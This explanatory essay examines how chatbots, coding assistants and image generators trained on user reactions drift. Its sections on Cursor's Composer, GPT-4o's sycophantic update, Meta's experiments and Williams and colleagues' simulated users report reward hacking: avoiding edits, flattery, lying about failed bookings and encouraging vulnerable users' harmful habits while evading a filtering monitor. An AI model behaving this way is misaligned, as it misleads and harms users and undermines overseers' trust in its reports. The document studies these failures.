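Karpathy considers this arrangement a very poor optimiser. A generated video, by contrast, comes from a neural network, which is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the video. A company could therefore choose a goal, such as engagement or clicks on advertisements, and adjust the generator directly toward it instead of depending on somebody happening to make the right video.

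The calculation has a missing link, however. A person either clicks or doesn't, and no formula gives the effect of changing one pixel on that decision. To follow the slope all the way from engagement back to the weights, the company needs a network $\hat R$ that predicts a user's reaction. With $G_\theta(z)$ as the video made from noise $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \hat R\big(u,G_\theta(z)\big)=\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}$$

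The first factor comes from the predictor and is only as good as the predictor's model of people. The second comes from the generator, as Karpathy says.

The company could avoid the predictor by using reinforcement learning on real clicks, since methods such as DPOK need only the value of the reward. But single clicks are very noisy. A standard test needs about 31,000 views of each video to reliably distinguish one that 5% of viewers click from one that 5.5% click. A popular human-made video can get that many views, but a video made for one person has only one viewer. Training can average over many videos, so it doesn't need to settle every comparison, but it would still need an enormous number of reactions to learn fine distinctions.

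A predictor makes better use of the data by generalising from one video to another, but optimising against it also favours videos whose engagement it overestimates. If predicted and real engagement follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.62, the figure for EngageNet, a video predicted to be 3 standard deviations above average would really be about 1.9 above, on average. JD.com's predictor, which was right for 58.6% of pairs, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, which would reduce the real advantage to about 0.8 standard deviations. These figures apply to videos like those in the predictor's training data. Direct optimisation produces unfamiliar videos, for which the predictor may be much less accurate.

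This kind of reward hacking limits Karpathy's optimiser but does not necessarily protect viewers. If the generator produces a flicker that the predictor scores highly but people find boring, new data will show that few people keep watching, and the company can refit the predictor. After enough corrections, the remaining tricks will be those that do hold attention. A more accurate predictor of viewing time would reduce the company's wasted effort but increase the risk Karpathy had in mind, because people can keep watching something they later regret.

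Karpathy adds that a company might get strong results by repeatedly improving prompts without changing the model's weights. This avoids the cost of retraining a video model, and Kuaishou already does something similar with its personalised video advertisements.

The measured gains are much smaller than the predictions. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that optimised video could be 10 or 100 times as addictive as anything people can now imagine, and could raise viewing from three hours a day to twelve, but offers no experimental evidence for either figure. At Kuaishou, generated videos and the rest of the full system added just under 1% to advertising revenue beyond what the new recommender codes had achieved. That test doesn't refute Karpathy, because it measured revenue instead of viewing time and did not optimise the generator's weights. But the small gain is a reason to treat very large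 estimates with caution until someone compares a generated feed trained on viewing time with an ordinary ranked feed.

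## Failures reported in chatbots and coding tools trained on user reactions

Makers of chatbots and coding assistants have published more about training on users' reactions than image companies have. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have all described models that learned to get better reactions by behaving worse. Cursor's account is the most relevant here because it is the only one that describes a model updated every few hours.

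### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an assistant, Composer, that reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained how the company trains Composer on customers' sessions. The editor records what people do after Composer responds, and Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Before release, the new version must pass a set of tests, including Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, without a significant drop in scores. The cycle takes about five hours, which is practical because customers usually react to an edit within an hour.

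The cycle is added to ordinary training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first phase that improves a model's knowledge of code and a second phase of large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer does most of its learning in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it. Training on live sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

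They also argue that fast updates make training safer in one respect, by keeping the training data close to what the current version produces. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. A slower loop therefore isn't automatically safer, although it leaves more time for inspection.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no test length, sample size or error margins. Part of the reward came from edits, so the first figure may be close to what the training rewarded and is weak evidence of independent improvement. The drop in dissatisfied messages is more reassuring, unless those messages were also part of the reward.

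Cursor has since replaced the model. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported the May release of Composer 2.5, which is built on the same open-source checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, another company's model. Starting again from a different base would probably remove much of the drift that had built up in the old weights, so replacing models regularly could partly counteract drift.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

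Composer works through tool calls, which are structured commands such as a request to read a file. Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data, so they could never earn a negative reward. Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a real attempt risked a negative reward.

If a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls, whose probability training never lowers. This arithmetic explains the broken calls without any intention, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. The researchers fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a real attempt at −0.4 is again the better option. They don't say how they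 first noticed the problem.

The second fault was that Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and a question produced no edit that could score badly. This fault was harder to see because a good assistant does ask what the programmer meant when a request is ambiguous.

If a question scored 0 in the example above, this drift would stop by itself once Composer was asking whenever its chance of a good edit was below 50% and making the edit otherwise. In Cursor's system it did not stop, because of a quirk in the reward function that Jackson and colleagues mention but don't describe. They say the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They caught the decline by monitoring that share, then changed the reward function to stabilise it.

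Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from both cases. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will notice, so each reward hack becomes a bug report. Their argument holds if the reward captures what users want, but both faults arose because it didn't. Even if programmers got tired of needless questions, the model still earned more reward by asking them. Engineers ended both faults by changing the reward, so neither case meets the third condition for runaway optimisation, but neither shows that users' reactions alone would have corrected the model.

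In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. If so, a model could pass tests in a simulated environment before release and still misbehave with customers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

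OpenAI updated GPT-4o periodically, with five major updates in about a year. For each one, it combined many separately tested changes into a single model and evaluated that model before launch. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

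A small example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ in the total, flattery wins when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w \;>\; 0.8(1-w)+0.5w$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds one third. A change that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest reply ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size takes $w$ to 0.4 and puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. A test of either change alone would find nothing wrong.

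Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It launched the update because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward, since OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests.

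By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The contribution of the thumbs data is less certain. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Both posts are the company's own accounts of its mistake, and neither includes measurements comparing the model with and without the new reward. The explanation does fit what researchers have found elsewhere.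 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking and notes that training on preferences can penalise an accurate answer when it contradicts the user's bias.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the episode can't show what would have happened over many rounds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran repeated rounds with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating that this model expected to give:

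$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

The software labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from replies individually labelled good or bad. The retrained chatbot held the next round of conversations.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
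|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of an error that the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

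The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unlikely among real people seeking help. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users sensible and only a few easily influenced, and gave the chatbot a short description of each user. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't say that these users were easily influenced.

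Two percent of users can be enough because training uses only the highest and lowest ratings. In a mixed batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve susceptible users, but only ten conversations would get a thumbs-up label. If all three susceptible users gave top ratings, they would supply almost a third of the positive examples. Sensible users would rate the same advice poorly, so the chatbot could get the highest ratings overall by treating the two groups differently.

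Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data, and it made the problem harder to detect by improving the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch. Ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

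The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the researchers arranged for the risky action to turn out well. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with real users, which Williams and colleagues say would be expensive and could be unethical. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers partial support from a different set-up, in which automated judges followed written rules that described supportiveness as validation and deference. Training with GRPO amplified the model's tendency to agree.

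### Meta's experiments with real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on real people. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers trained a network to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction a different weight in each alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the three versions.

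| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real Love reactions, but nobody had trained those versions to raise the score. In the training data, people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the most weight on the score began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply.

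A better predictor might have stopped the repeated goodbyes, since users probably didn't give hearts to those. It would not have removed the underlying bias, because people do give hearts to warm farewells. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer asked too many. Cursor's reward made asking a question safe, while Meta's favoured replies that ended the conversation. Knowing that a system trains on engagement therefore isn't enough to predict how it will fail.

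Love reactions are also very rare, at about 1 per 1,000 replies, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The helpfulness figures come from a network rather than from people.

Meta has also trained a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came out after the public launch in July 2024, about one a month until April 2025. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions raised both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much active users used them).

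Version 12 was the exception. Its replies beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, against a usual range of 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time when scored by a second reward model trained on internal conversations. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that a very high win rate is a warning sign, and now aim for about 60% and try to stay below 65%.

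Nie and colleagues also tried predicting thumbs-up reactions and decided that the predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward. People tend to skip the button when the chatbot asks a useful question and press it when the conversation ends, often after flattery. The team used the predictors only to help choose which finished replies went into the training data.

CharacterFlywheel is some evidence that repeated training for engagement need not end badly. Over the series, the model became less preachy and refused fewer harmless requests. By version 8, it broke its characters' instructions in 5.8% of replies, down from 26.6% in version 2. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama 3 model it came from. Meta's staff also had to change the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce faults such as the emojis. Nie and colleagues report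 no measure of whether people were glad, months later, that they had spent time talking to the model.

### Release gates and rollback

All these companies test their models before release, and all found faults that the tests had missed or that arose despite them. OpenAI's release gate, the set of tests that can block a new version, had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. That gives human testers a stronger veto, but a company could not easily arrange days of human testing for a model that changes every five hours.

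Developers can run simple counts that often. Cursor tracks how frequently Composer edits code. Nie and colleagues track emojis, reply length and stock phrases, and compare how common each is in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected. An image service could do the same with saturation, close-up faces and centred subjects. If 60% of chosen pictures but only 40% of rejected ones had a centred subject, the developer would know that the next update would probably favour centred subjects. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) goes further by predicting several named user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction, so that a developer can see which behaviour a reward hack exploits.

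Rollback limits the damage from faulty updates that reach users. It is simpler for periodic updates, where the previous version has usually had months of use. A model updated every five hours would have gone through about ten versions between Friday, when OpenAI finished its release, and Sunday, when it diagnosed the fault, and the developer would have to work out which was the last good one. If the developer restored old weights but kept the same reward and the reactions already collected, the next few updates would tend to reproduce the fault. The developer would have to stop the updates, correct the reward and discard or rescore the affected data before starting again.

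### From words to pictures

The incentive behind these failures is not specific to text, and image models trained against fixed scores have already shown visual reward hacking. The particular tricks that chatbots and coding tools learned are harder to generalize to image generators.

Cursor's broken tool calls came from a decision about which examples to discard, and an image service has to make the same kind of decision. Suppose 100 people see pictures in style A, and 10 download them, 2 complain and 88 leave without reacting. Another 100 see style B, and 30 download, 10 complain and 60 leave without reacting. Style B gave three times as many people a picture they wanted to keep, but if the service discards the examples with no reaction, style A looks better, with 83% positive reactions against 75%.

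A model can't ask a clarifying question in an image, but it can avoid the difficult part of a request. If users reject deformed hands and don't mind missing ones, training will favour images of people with their hands in their pockets. Complaints would fall, but the model would become less useful for pictures that need visible hands, such as one of a pianist. Counting visible hands in each version's images would reveal this, just as counting edits revealed the problem at Cursor.

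A model that edits users' photographs could learn to flatter them by making them look younger or slimmer. It is much harder to call this a failure than a chatbot's false claim to have booked a ticket, which was wrong whatever the user thought of it, because some users want to look younger or slimmer in their photographs. Whether an image is faulty can also depend on its use. A dramatic sky may suit a film poster but not a property listing, and the same click could come from a user making either one.

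Deception is probably a smaller risk with image generators, because the user can see the entire picture, whereas the simulated customer couldn't see the failed booking. It could still happen when users can't judge what they see. For example, someone who asks for a diagram of the heart may approve an attractive one with the vessels in the wrong place. Targeting requires information about the user, and a basic image generator gets only a prompt. A service that adds a personal profile or chat history could treat a small group badly without much effect on its average scores.

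Text and image systems also increasingly work together. In CharacterFlywheel, the chatbot writes prompts for a separate image model, and from version 10 it could add pictures to the conversation without being asked. Pictures on request raised the breadth of engagement by 1.7% over a text-only version, and version 10, which included other improvements, raised it another 2.1%. So, as in Sora's feed, users' reactions can change which pictures people see without an update to the image model.
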